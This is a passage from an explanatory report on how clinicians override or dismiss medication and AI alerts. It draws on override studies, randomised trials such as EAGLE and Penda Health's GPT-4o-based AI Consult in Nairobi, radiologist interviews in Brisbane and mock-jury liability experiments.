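Doctors' stated reasons aren't a reliable guide to whether an override was appropriate either. At one hospital, reviewers found that when doctors selected "inaccurate warning" as their reason, 40 of 48 overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, but none of 15 overrides of drug interaction alerts were. The logs can also make doctors look more compliant than they are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many doctors who seemed to have accepted an alert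 later ordered the same drug again, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

### Harm after an override

In the Boston units, two pharmacists independently judged whether each of 2,448 overrides was appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know the pharmacists' verdicts, then looked for harm in patients who had received the drug. They found 16.5 harmful events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of harm were about six times as high for inappropriate overrides.

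Those rates imply that about 43 of the 56 events followed appropriate overrides and about 13 followed inappropriate ones, because appropriate overrides were much more common. With perfect judgment, the doctors would have prevented at most about a quarter of the harm. The rest followed decisions that experts endorsed, often because a patient needed a risky drug and the doctor had no better choice.

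Even the count of 56 events may overstate the harm, because reviewers judged the drug to be only a possible cause of 52 of them. Many were changes on a heart tracing that signal a higher risk of a dangerous rhythm, although one patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later.

Earlier research found less harm. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a study led by Adrian Wong of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified only seven harmful events, which were again more likely after inappropriate overrides. PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* describes a study of alerts about doses above the usual maximum. Reviewers judged almost 90% of those overrides appropriate, and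 insulin was the drug most often involved.

That general record would have been no help with the San Francisco overdose, where the size of the excess was a better guide.

These intensive care figures may not apply elsewhere. Intensive care staff observe patients constantly, so they can often catch a bad reaction early. An outpatient who takes the wrong dose at home lacks that protection, and reviewers judged only 29% of the overrides of kidney alerts for outpatients to be appropriate.

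### Whether repetition wears clinicians down

If alert fatigue is real, clinicians who see more alerts should override a larger share of them. The data on outpatient kidney alerts seem to fit this prediction. The 544 prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer alerts overrode 70% of them on average, while the 40 who triggered more than 20 overrode 90.5%.

But the prescribers who saw the most alerts may have had different patients, including more people with stable kidney disease who had taken the same drug for years. Frequent overriding could also cause frequent alerts, because a doctor who accepts an alert and changes the drug won't see that alert again for that patient, while a doctor who overrides it may see it at every renewal. Measuring fatigue as Ray and colleagues propose would mean following the same prescribers over time. The prescribers who overrode most often also made fewer appropriate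 overrides, which is consistent with fatigue, but the difference was small.

Clinicians were less likely to answer a TREWS alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. But those who had recently answered a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to answer the next one promptly. Familiarity may make the alerts easier to use, or some clinicians may be more willing than others to answer them.

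Over five years, radiologists likewise became less inclined to reject flags for lung clots. Repetition may do little harm when most alerts are right, but it is probably more damaging when clinicians keep seeing the same useless warning.

In 2015, the Boston hospital replaced its own record system with a commercial one. Staff had spent years adjusting the old system's medication alerts to remove unhelpful ones, and the new system didn't include those adjustments. The number of alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode certain types much more often. Some of the extra overrides may reflect fatigue, but clinicians were right to override many of the added alerts.

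### Going back over disagreements with AI

Reviews of medication overrides could serve as a model for reviewing overrides of AI alerts. In a discordance review, someone checks the cases in which the clinician and the software disagreed. For the lung-clot software, chest specialists would reread the scans behind the roughly 940 rejected flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis didn't do this, which is the main reason we can't tell from their data who was right.

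Rereading all 940 scans wouldn't take many specialists, because over five years they come to fewer than four a week across all eight sites. Even a random sample would be informative. If specialists reread 100 of the scans and found a clot in 20, the true share would probably lie between 13% and 29%, or between about 120 and 270 missed clots over the five years.

To limit hindsight bias, the specialists shouldn't know what the radiologist or the AI decided, and the scans they review should include some on which the two agreed. The specialists should also say whether each finding would have changed the patient's treatment.

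If a specialist reads the scan within a day, the patient can still get treatment. A review months later can only help future patients, although by then the reviewer may know more about what happened to the original patient.

The reviewers would also need to know whether the first radiologist had seen the flag. The record of hovering gives some indication, but a one-click reply such as "flag seen, no clot" would be better. If nobody had looked at the flags on most of the missed clots, the hospital should change how the alert appears on the screen. If radiologists had looked at the flags and rejected them, a more visible alert wouldn't help much, and the hospital would do better to show those radiologists the scans they got wrong.

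## Randomised trials: whether alerts change care and outcomes

Hospital records can't easily show whether accepting an alert helps patients, because clinicians tend to accept alerts for the patients whose illness is easiest to see. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning clinicians or patients at random to a group that gets alerts or a group that doesn't. Researchers then compare all the patients in the two groups, including those whose alerts nobody followed.

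An alert helps a patient only if the software sends it, a clinician sees it, someone acts on it, and the action improves the patient's health. Suppose clinicians see 80 of 100 correct alerts and act on half of those, and the action helps one in five of those patients. Then only 8 of the 100 patients benefit, and a trial that counts deaths or complications could easily miss an effect that small.

### Flagged patients who never had the heart scan

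The EAGLE trial at the Mayo Clinic tested a program that looks for a low ejection fraction (the heart pumping out too little of its blood with each beat) on an ECG. *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the patients had no sign or diagnosis of heart failure and had an ordinary ECG between August 2019 and March 2020. The program analysed everyone's ECG, but only clinicians in randomly chosen care teams got the results. The researchers could therefore compare flagged patients whose clinicians knew about the flag with those whose clinicians didn't.

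The Mayo team worked hard to get clinicians to see the alert. *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team developed its report over several rounds with groups of physicians. If the result was positive, the clinician got an email suggesting an echocardiogram. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for rejecting it got further emails, according to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*.

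The main results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 and covered 22,641 patients. Clinicians who received the AI results diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of their patients within 90 days, compared with 1.6% in the other group. The difference is about one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. A review, *Advancements in Heart Failure Diagnosis and Management using Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a 32% improvement, which is correct as a change in the odds.

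Among flagged patients, 49.6% had an echocardiogram if their clinician got the alert, compared with 38.1% if the clinician didn't. The alert led to more scans, but about half of the patients whose clinicians got it still went without one. Most of the possible benefit was therefore lost at the third step, after the email had gone out.

The diagnoses suggest that clinicians left out some flagged patients who needed a scan as much as those they scanned. Clinicians found a low ejection fraction in 19.5% of flagged patients with the alert and 14.5% without it. For every 100 flagged patients, the alert added about 11.5 scans and 5 diagnoses, so roughly 43% of the extra scans found a low ejection fraction, compared with 38% of the scans ordered without the alert. If clinicians had already been scanning the patients who most needed it, the extra scans should have found disease less often.

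These figures are imprecise, and we can't tell from them how many of the unscanned patients were ill. Some may have been too frail to benefit, and others may have refused. The trial also ended as COVID-19 was closing clinics, which may have delayed some of the last scans. Still, an echocardiogram is so harmless that leaving half the patients unscanned would make sense only if they were much healthier than those scanned because of the alert.

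Rushlow and colleagues (2022) compared clinicians who often ordered the scan after receiving alerts with those who seldom did. Those who ordered it often were about twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction in flagged patients, as expected, since the diagnosis requires a scan. They were also more often nurse practitioners and physician assistants than doctors, and tended to have less complicated patients. In more complicated patients, as with the TREWS sepsis alerts, other illnesses may have given clinicians more ways to explain an abnormal result and more urgent problems to deal with.

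An English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, seems to have lost its effect at the same step. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that Hill and colleagues used software to identify high-risk people among 23,745 patients at six clinics, so that those at high risk could be offered a test. Doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related disorder in 5.63% of high-risk people in the screening group and 4.93% in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

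Among those who had the test, the figure was 9.41%. Comparing them with everyone in the other group undoes the randomisation, because people who turn up for a heart test may already have palpitations or worry about their hearts. The figure therefore doesn't show that the software worked and that too few people took the test.

### Two trials on hospital wards in Taiwan

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested a similar ECG alert on patients already in hospital. The alert didn't lead to more echocardiograms, which about 17% of patients had in each group. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review that compares this trial with EAGLE, explains that doctors on non-cardiology wards consulted a cardiologist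 about high-risk patients more often. The scans then went to patients more likely to need them, and a larger share of scans found disease.

Here the alert changed what clinicians did, but deaths were nearly equal in the two groups, at 4.3% and 4.5%. According to the review, neither trial was designed to show whether patients benefit. An earlier diagnosis of heart failure can lead to earlier treatment, but the treatment may take years to prevent a death.

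Another Taiwanese trial, by Lin and colleagues (2024), did find fewer deaths. Its program used the ECG to estimate a patient's overall risk of dying instead of looking for one disease. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. In the alert group, physicians got a report and a warning message if a patient's ECG suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. Most of the benefit was in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death was about 31% lower in the alert group.

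The researchers also found that high-risk patients received more intensive care when their doctor got the warning. This makes the result more believable, because it gives a plausible explanation of how the alert could have helped patients survive. Unlike most patients in EAGLE, these patients were already in hospital, many were in immediate danger, and their doctors could act within hours.

Each of the 39 physicians could have patients in both groups, which makes the result harder to interpret. Physicians who learned from the warnings might also have taken better care of patients whose warnings were withheld, which would hide some of the benefit. But physicians who had grown used to getting warnings might have taken the lack of one as a good sign, even for a high-risk patient, which would make the alert look more effective than it was. A trial that randomised whole hospitals would avoid both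 problems. The review found no other randomised trial with a drop in deaths as its main result, so the finding needs repeating before hospitals rely on it.

### Kidney alerts that led to no benefit

Lin's result is unusual, and a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, shows that it may not carry over to other alerts. Wilson and colleagues (2021) randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. In the alert group, clinicians saw a pop-up, triggered by a fixed rule about blood tests, that identified the kidney injury and linked to a set of suggested orders. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% in the other group.

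Clinicians changed some of their care after the alert, so ignored alerts do not fully explain the lack of benefit. No drug reverses this kind of injury, and many of the clinicians had presumably seen the blood test already. In terms of Pauker and Kassirer's threshold, the benefit of acting on even a correct alert may therefore have been close to zero for many patients.

The results were worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the other group. Only 765 patients in the trial were at these hospitals, so chance may explain part of the difference. The alert may also have caused harm, perhaps by prompting doctors to give unnecessary fluids or stop drugs that patients needed. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but the figures are a good reason not to assume that an extra alert is harmless until a trial has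 shown it.

### An AI tool that checks clinicians' notes in Nairobi

The trials so far each used software that detects one problem. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool that looks for many kinds of mistakes. It sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o, which checks them for errors in the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment. Most patients at the clinics see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and usually works without a doctor in the room.

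Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 4-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow warning then prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. A fever can explain a fast heartbeat, so she could easily have dismissed the warning. She heard a whoosh through a stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed that the boy had been born with a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home on any other day.

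The first version of the tool, in 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button to ask for it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that officers used it in about 60% of visits and often didn't follow correct advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 visits from that period, and officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of them.

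The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 such recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool's advice fully removed a risk present in the officer's first notes. The officers ignored a lot of good advice, but they also accepted much of the harmful advice. Radiologists make the same mixture of errors in reader experiments.

Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. If the true rate was 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be about 3 in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers must have been using different standards or looking at quite different cases.

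### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda introduced a second version that runs automatically each time an officer finishes a section of the notes. A green tick means the software found no problem. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious risk, and the officer must read and acknowledge it before continuing. The officer can then change the notes or leave them.

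Early on, the tool gave a red alert whenever part of a patient's history was missing. These alerts weren't unreasonable, but following them all would have meant taking a much longer history than was usual at Penda, so the developers made the rule more lenient. They kept red alerts for missing vital signs, because an officer can't choose the right tests without them.

Timing also mattered, because even a correct and visible alert can be useless if it arrives too late. In one early design, the software checked the notes only when the patient was about to go to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone for medicine.

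Korom and colleagues tested the second version by randomly giving it to about half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other officers, the software ran in the background without showing its results, so the researchers knew which alerts those officers would have received. The study covers 39,849 visits between January and April 2025.

The main measure of whether officers acted on serious warnings was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one section of the notes was still red at the end. At first this was 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the red alerts had made hardly any difference, even though they had to acknowledge each one.

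By the end of the study, the share had fallen to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Several things had changed in between:

- The software became faster and returned its results in under three seconds on average. Slow responses had meant that alerts came too late.
- Colleagues who used the tool well coached others, and managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care.
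- Each officer was told how often they left visits in red and how they compared with their peers. Many were surprised.
- Coaches taught officers to write their notes during the visit.

Penda made these changes at about the same time, so the study can't show which mattered most. But the comparison group makes it unlikely that easier cases or a general improvement at the clinics caused the fall.

Part of the fall came from officers making fewer mistakes in the first place. In the group with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red result dropped from 45% to 35%. If few visits turned red only later on, officers in this group still left a serious warning in place in about 57% of the visits that started red (20 out of 35) at the end of the study, after the coaching. In the other group, at least 80% of the visits that started red also finished red.

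### Whether the remaining red alerts were right

A lower share of visits left in red is good only if the alerts were right. Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rate a sample of the visits. The table shows how often the doctors found a clinically meaningful error, by the final colour in each area. It includes visits in which the officer never saw the colour.

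| Area of the notes | Errors when red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For treatment, a red alert was a strong sign of a mistake. For diagnosis, the doctors found no meaningful error in more than half of the visits left in red, so an officer who rejected such an alert would often have been right. For tests, the colour did not indicate whether the officer had made a mistake. Rewarding officers for clearing every red alert would therefore push them to order tests that patients may not need.

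The doctors also found a treatment error in a third of the visits that the software had passed with a green tick, and an officer who had learned to trust the tick might have stopped looking for errors. But the doctors' ratings are uncertain, because two doctors who rated the same visit agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict.

Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors during the main part of the study. In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. The raters saw only the written notes, and an officer can write better notes without giving better care. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. About 60%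 of patients didn't answer. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The larger question of whether patients benefited

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a more independent trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the study. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted treatment as having failed if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had suffered from a missed diagnosis.

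Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted share was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics, such as Zimmerman, where the AI group had 1,088 patients and the other group 401. However, the result is weak evidence that AI reduces treatment failures because its direction depends on the adjustment.

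Too few treatments failed for the trial to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which would be a large effect for on-screen advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Much of the effect may also have been lost at the third step. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed the advice completely in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these include all 195 cases in which the officer followed the advice completely, the physicians considered 521 of the other 805 decisions unjustified.

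That is some of the most direct evidence on wrongful dismissals of AI advice in real care, but the physicians had seen the software's advice before they judged the officer, and it may have swayed them. They also worked from the records, and an officer might have known that a patient couldn't pay for a test, or had already tried a drug, without writing it down.

Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no rewards or pressure to use the tool. It began four days after the earlier study ended, mostly at the same clinics, so some officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool before. They may have kept good habits they learned from it, which would narrow the gap between the groups.

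The tool changed what officers wrote, and a panel was more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and notes as good when the officer had AI. But officers still prescribed antibiotics to about three-quarters of patients with a fever whether or not they had the tool, so changing this habit may take more than an on-screen warning.

### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

Alerts can also fail at the second step, when nobody looks at them. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested SHAKED in an emergency department. SHAKED suggests diagnoses and treatments, but doctors have to open it to see them. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports that the study compared two parallel units over four weeks, with 1,138 patients in total. He doesn't say that the patients were randomised, so the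 units may have differed in other ways.

Doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each hour of the shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

The system's accuracy doesn't seem to have been the problem, since reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled suggestions as appropriate. Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors late in a shift may also be busier or finishing with patients whose diagnosis they already know. They were still about three times as likely to open the system when they needed a radiology consultation, so they hadn't stopped using it altogether.

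Patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department in both units. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports the developers' claim that the system shortened admission by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. In the study, consultations were only about 9 minutes shorter, and that difference could have been due to chance. A hospital that compares its own waiting times before and after buying a system can easily credit the software with improvements that had other causes.

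Better explanations or more accurate advice would not have helped patients whose doctors never opened the system. The hospital would first have to show doctors the suggestions, ideally without making them click through another screen for every patient.

### Interruptions and severity grades

Showing an alert during the visit seems to work better than sending a message for later. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2023) compared the two in BETTER CARE-HF, a trial that tried to get cardiologists to prescribe a recommended heart failure drug. Cardiologists prescribed it to 29.6% of eligible patients with an alert during the visit, 15.6% with periodic messages that listed several patients at once, and 11.7% with neither. These were ordinary rule-based reminders, but the result suggests that EAGLE's emails may not have been the best way to reach clinicians.

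Strom and colleagues (2010) tested whether requiring clinicians to respond to a warning made them more likely to heed it. The trial randomised clinicians who were about to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a combination that can cause bleeding. Some saw a standard warning they could ignore, while others had to respond before continuing. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the warnings that required a response and 28% of those that didn't, so requiring a response did not lead them to drop more orders. The officers in Nairobi also had to acknowledge every red alert and, at first, changed almost nothing.

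Doctors may accept more alerts when the alerts are sorted by severity. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two Boston hospitals that warned doctors about drug interactions. One blocked the most dangerous combinations, interrupted the doctor for moderate ones and showed warnings about the mildest without interrupting. The other interrupted the doctor for all three. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderate warnings at the first hospital and 10% at the second.

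The moderate warnings interrupted doctors at both hospitals, so the difference may be due to the other alerts that appeared alongside them. A doctor who isn't constantly interrupted over trivial interactions has more reason to read the next pop-up. But this wasn't a randomised trial, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways. Grading also helps only if the grades are right, and Penda's red alerts for tests marked no more errors than the green ones.

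### Written reasons and hard stops

Requiring clinicians to give a reason can work if their colleagues will see it. Meeker and colleagues (2016) ran a trial at 47 American primary care practices, where doctors often prescribed antibiotics for infections the drugs don't help. In some practices, doctors who ordered one had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in these practices. It also fell from 24.1% to 13.1% in practices without any such measure, so the written reason accounts for only about 7 points of the drop.

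In the same trial, telling doctors how they compared with the best performers worked nearly as well. This supports the idea that Penda's rankings helped reduce its share of visits left in red.

Typing a reason takes a doctor more effort than picking "patient does not have sepsis" from a menu, and it gives the next reader something to check. If a hospital required a typed reason for every false alert, doctors would also have less time for patients. In EAGLE's gentler approach, clinicians who hadn't ordered a scan got reminders until they gave a reason, but half of the flagged patients still weren't scanned. It seems sensible to ask for a typed reason only when the alert is usually right and missing the disease would be serious.

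A hard stop goes further and blocks the order. In another 2010 trial, Strom and colleagues tested a nearly complete block on ordering warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can also cause dangerous bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group. By that measure, the hard stop was far more effective than the other designs.

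However, four patients who urgently needed one of the drugs got it late, and the ethics board ended the trial early. The hard stop prevented about 85 orders compared with usual practice, or about 21 for each known delay. If a delay is about as bad as a serious bleed, the hard stop would be worthwhile only if more than about 5% of those orders would have caused such a bleed. The balance is uncertain because there were only four known delays and some clinicians may have ordered the drug again later.

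Most AI alerts would be even worse candidates for a hard stop. The interaction between these two drugs is well known, and a rule can identify the combination with certainty. But most AI flags for a rare disease are false, so a block would delay care for many patients who don't have it. Penda's red pop-up is a compromise, because the officer has to look at it but can still decide what to do.

### Sending the alert to someone else first

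A hospital can also send the alert to a nurse, a specialist or a review team before it reaches the treating doctor. Trials provide less evidence about this than about the other features, because they usually test a whole system instead of comparing recipients for the same alert.

Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises a study in which nurses used an AI tool to decide how urgently each arriving patient needed care. With the tool, they more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. The nurses received the tool's output when they had to make a decision anyway, which is an advantage over an alert that interrupts other work. The study doesn't show whether doctors would have used the information better or worse.

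In Tsai's trial, ward doctors responded to ECG alerts by consulting a cardiologist, and the scans then found more disease even though the number of scans did not rise. This also suggests that a hospital could send such alerts straight to a cardiologist instead of waiting for the ward doctor to ask, much as the EchoNext trial team called Louie Quiros back for a scan itself.

EAGLE shows that it would be most useful to compare ways of following up an alert. Researchers could randomly assign flagged patients either to the usual email or to a small team that contacts the patient and books the echocardiogram, unless the patient's own clinician objects. Patients assigned to the team would be scanned by default, and a clinician would have to decide explicitly to dismiss the alert. The trial would also show how much heart disease there is among the half of flagged patients who would otherwise never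 be scanned.

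## Interviews, surveys and mock juries: reasons, responsibility and oversight

A trial can show that clinicians did not scan half of the flagged patients, but not why. When researchers ask clinicians for their reasons, some worry about who will be held responsible if a doctor overrules the software and is wrong. Experiments with mock juries suggest that this worry is reasonable. Who is held responsible also matters to regulators, because they rely on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes.

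### What radiologists in Brisbane said

Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, studied a commercial AI tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. They held 43 interviews at a large public hospital in Brisbane, Australia: 16 before the tool arrived, 9 during an eight-week rollout and 18 in the year afterwards. Most interviewees were consultant radiologists or registrars (doctors training to become radiologists).

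Before the AI tool was rolled out, one registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". Afterwards, some radiologists usually ignored it, in large part because of its false marks. One consultant compared it to "the registrar with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". Another complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel, and a registrar said it picked out things that weren't lung nodules.

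A record of false alarms is a legitimate reason to give a tool's flags less weight, but it can't help anyone identify the correct alert, as in the San Francisco overdose.

Radiologists also complained about clutter and lost time. A registrar said the tool "spits out so many images and random tables", and a consultant said that having to "verify each little dot" slowed the work down. Another consultant held finished reports back for hours in case AI results arrived after signing, even on scans where the tool might have nothing to add.

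Some radiologists had made up their minds before they saw the AI result. One consultant had usually written the report by then and tended not to change it. Another looked for nodules first, then compared them with the software's list. Both read the case before opening the AI result, as Pesapane advises, but only the second seems to have left the AI much chance of correcting a mistake.

A registrar who saw only "pictures with circles" wasn't sure what the tool was for. Several colleagues had received no formal training and worked it out for themselves. Nobody had properly explained the tool, and better explanations of individual marks wouldn't have solved that problem.

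### Reasons at the bedside

Most of the reasons that Naicker and colleagues report are about the tool, and none is that the patient looked well. This is unsurprising, since radiologists see images more often than they see patients. Nurses and emergency doctors have more opportunity to give that reason, but sepsis systems often record their decisions as a choice from a short menu.

A doctor at Ochsner who selects "the patient does not clinically have sepsis" might mean that the patient looks well, that kidney disease explains an abnormal blood test, or that the last five alerts were false. The next clinician would need to know which reason applied. Adam Hart's objection in Nevada was far more useful because he named the dialysis catheter.

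The table sets common reasons beside what earlier studies recorded.

| Reason | Where clinicians give it | Related behaviour on record |
|---|---|---|
| The patient looks well | Possibly behind "no sepsis" on a menu | Clinicians dismissed more correct TREWS alerts when patients were younger or lacked key symptoms |
| Another condition explains the finding | Possibly behind "no sepsis" on a menu | They also dismissed more when patients were severely ill in other ways |
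| The clinician already knew | Brisbane interviews; "treatment already adequate" at Ochsner | For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of lung-clot alerts came after the scan was open |
| Earlier alerts were false | Brisbane interviews | Radiologists rejected fewer lung-clot flags after the first year, when most flags had been right |
| The alert lacks an explanation | Brisbane interviews | Heatmaps made readers follow fewer wrong ratings; their effect on wrongful dismissals is unclear |
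| There is no time | Brisbane interviews | Clinicians dismissed more correct TREWS alerts between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m. |

The records broadly fit the reasons clinicians give, but the two come from different hospitals and software, so they can't show whether a clinician who blames false alarms dismisses alerts because of them.

### What clinicians can't report about themselves

Time pressure is one of the reasons for dismissing alerts that menus hide. A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert because the confirmation form takes too long still has to select "no sepsis", and may also believe that the patient doesn't have it.

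Clinicians are unaware of some of the influences on their decisions. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment seem to have counted the same shadow twice as evidence, but nobody would give that as a reason. In Stockholm, a reader who dismissed a mark flagged only by the AI could honestly say that it looked harmless. The readers' preference for flags raised by a single colleague over those raised by the AI alone became visible only across thousands of decisions.

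Interviews also depend on who takes part and what they are willing to admit. Naicker and colleagues studied one hospital and acknowledge that staff may have given answers they thought the department wanted. Few staff used the tool during the rollout, so opinions from that period may rest on little experience. The researchers recommend that future studies combine interviews with logs of how often people use the AI.

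The number of barriers the interviewers identified per interview rose from 3.5 before the rollout to 6.1 during it, then fell to 4.6 afterwards. The total was 56 before the rollout and 55 during it. It rose to 82 afterwards because they held twice as many interviews as during the rollout.

The main limitation of interviews is that they can't show whether a dismissal was right. That requires asking clinicians for their reason at the time and then checking the diagnosis, which a hospital could do as part of a discordance review. If "looks well" preceded a missed case far more often than "old scar at the marked spot", the hospital would know to question dismissals based on "looks well".

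### Worries about blame

Several of the Brisbane radiologists worried about the law. A registrar asked whether the vendor or the radiologist would be liable for the software's mistakes. A consultant described an attitude in radiology that "if it's on a screen, you have to comment on it". But another said that reporting every dot in the chest would produce a report "ten pages long, which nobody would ever read". Julie Kenny's radiologist had faced much the same choice about whether to comment on swirling in the bowel.

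Opinion within the profession is divided on who should take legal responsibility when an AI system causes harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The same article reports that over 52% of respondents to a Society of Breast Imaging survey worried about being sued, though that worry covers much more than AI.

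### How mock juries judged a missed finding

In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how an AI flag affects a jury's view of a radiologist. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and then decided whether the radiologist was liable. The patient with the brain bleed suffered irreversible brain damage, and the patient with lung cancer died.

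The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which didn't mention AI. In the others, the AI had either flagged the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants learned how often the AI made mistakes. The table shows the share who sided with the patient in four of the five versions, using figures from Brown University and from 2 Minute Medicine's *juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

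| Version | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| AI also found nothing, and jurors learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse when the AI had correctly flagged the abnormality. When the AI missed it too, the radiologist gained little protection, since the difference between 50.0% and 56.3% could easily be due to chance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, November 2026) gives the same 72.9% and 78.7%, but these figures come from Bernstein's 2025 experiment, so they don't confirm it independently.

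Telling jurors the AI's error rate changed their verdicts. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI "gets everything perfect", and that learning otherwise makes them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it. Bettelheim also reports fewer verdicts against doctors when jurors had this information.

Bernstein's explanation fits the third row of the table less well. In that row, the AI agreed with the radiologist, and the error rate was the share of its negative results that were wrong. If jurors had thought the AI infallible, its agreement should already have helped the radiologist a great deal. Perhaps jurors inferred from a low error rate that the bleed must have been hard to see, since software that seldom misses a bleed had missed this one.

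The most relevant number for a dismissed flag is the share of flags that are false, which was 82.5% in the population-wide breast-screening study. A juror who hears only that the AI found the cancer may picture a radiologist ignoring a clear warning, but might judge the radiologist differently after hearing that more than four in five such flags are false.

The radiologist couldn't justify every dismissal by citing the number. A 17.5% chance that a flag is right is well above a 3% threshold for follow-up, so the radiologist would still need a good reason, specific to the patient, to dismiss the flag.

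### American and German views of a rejected recommendation

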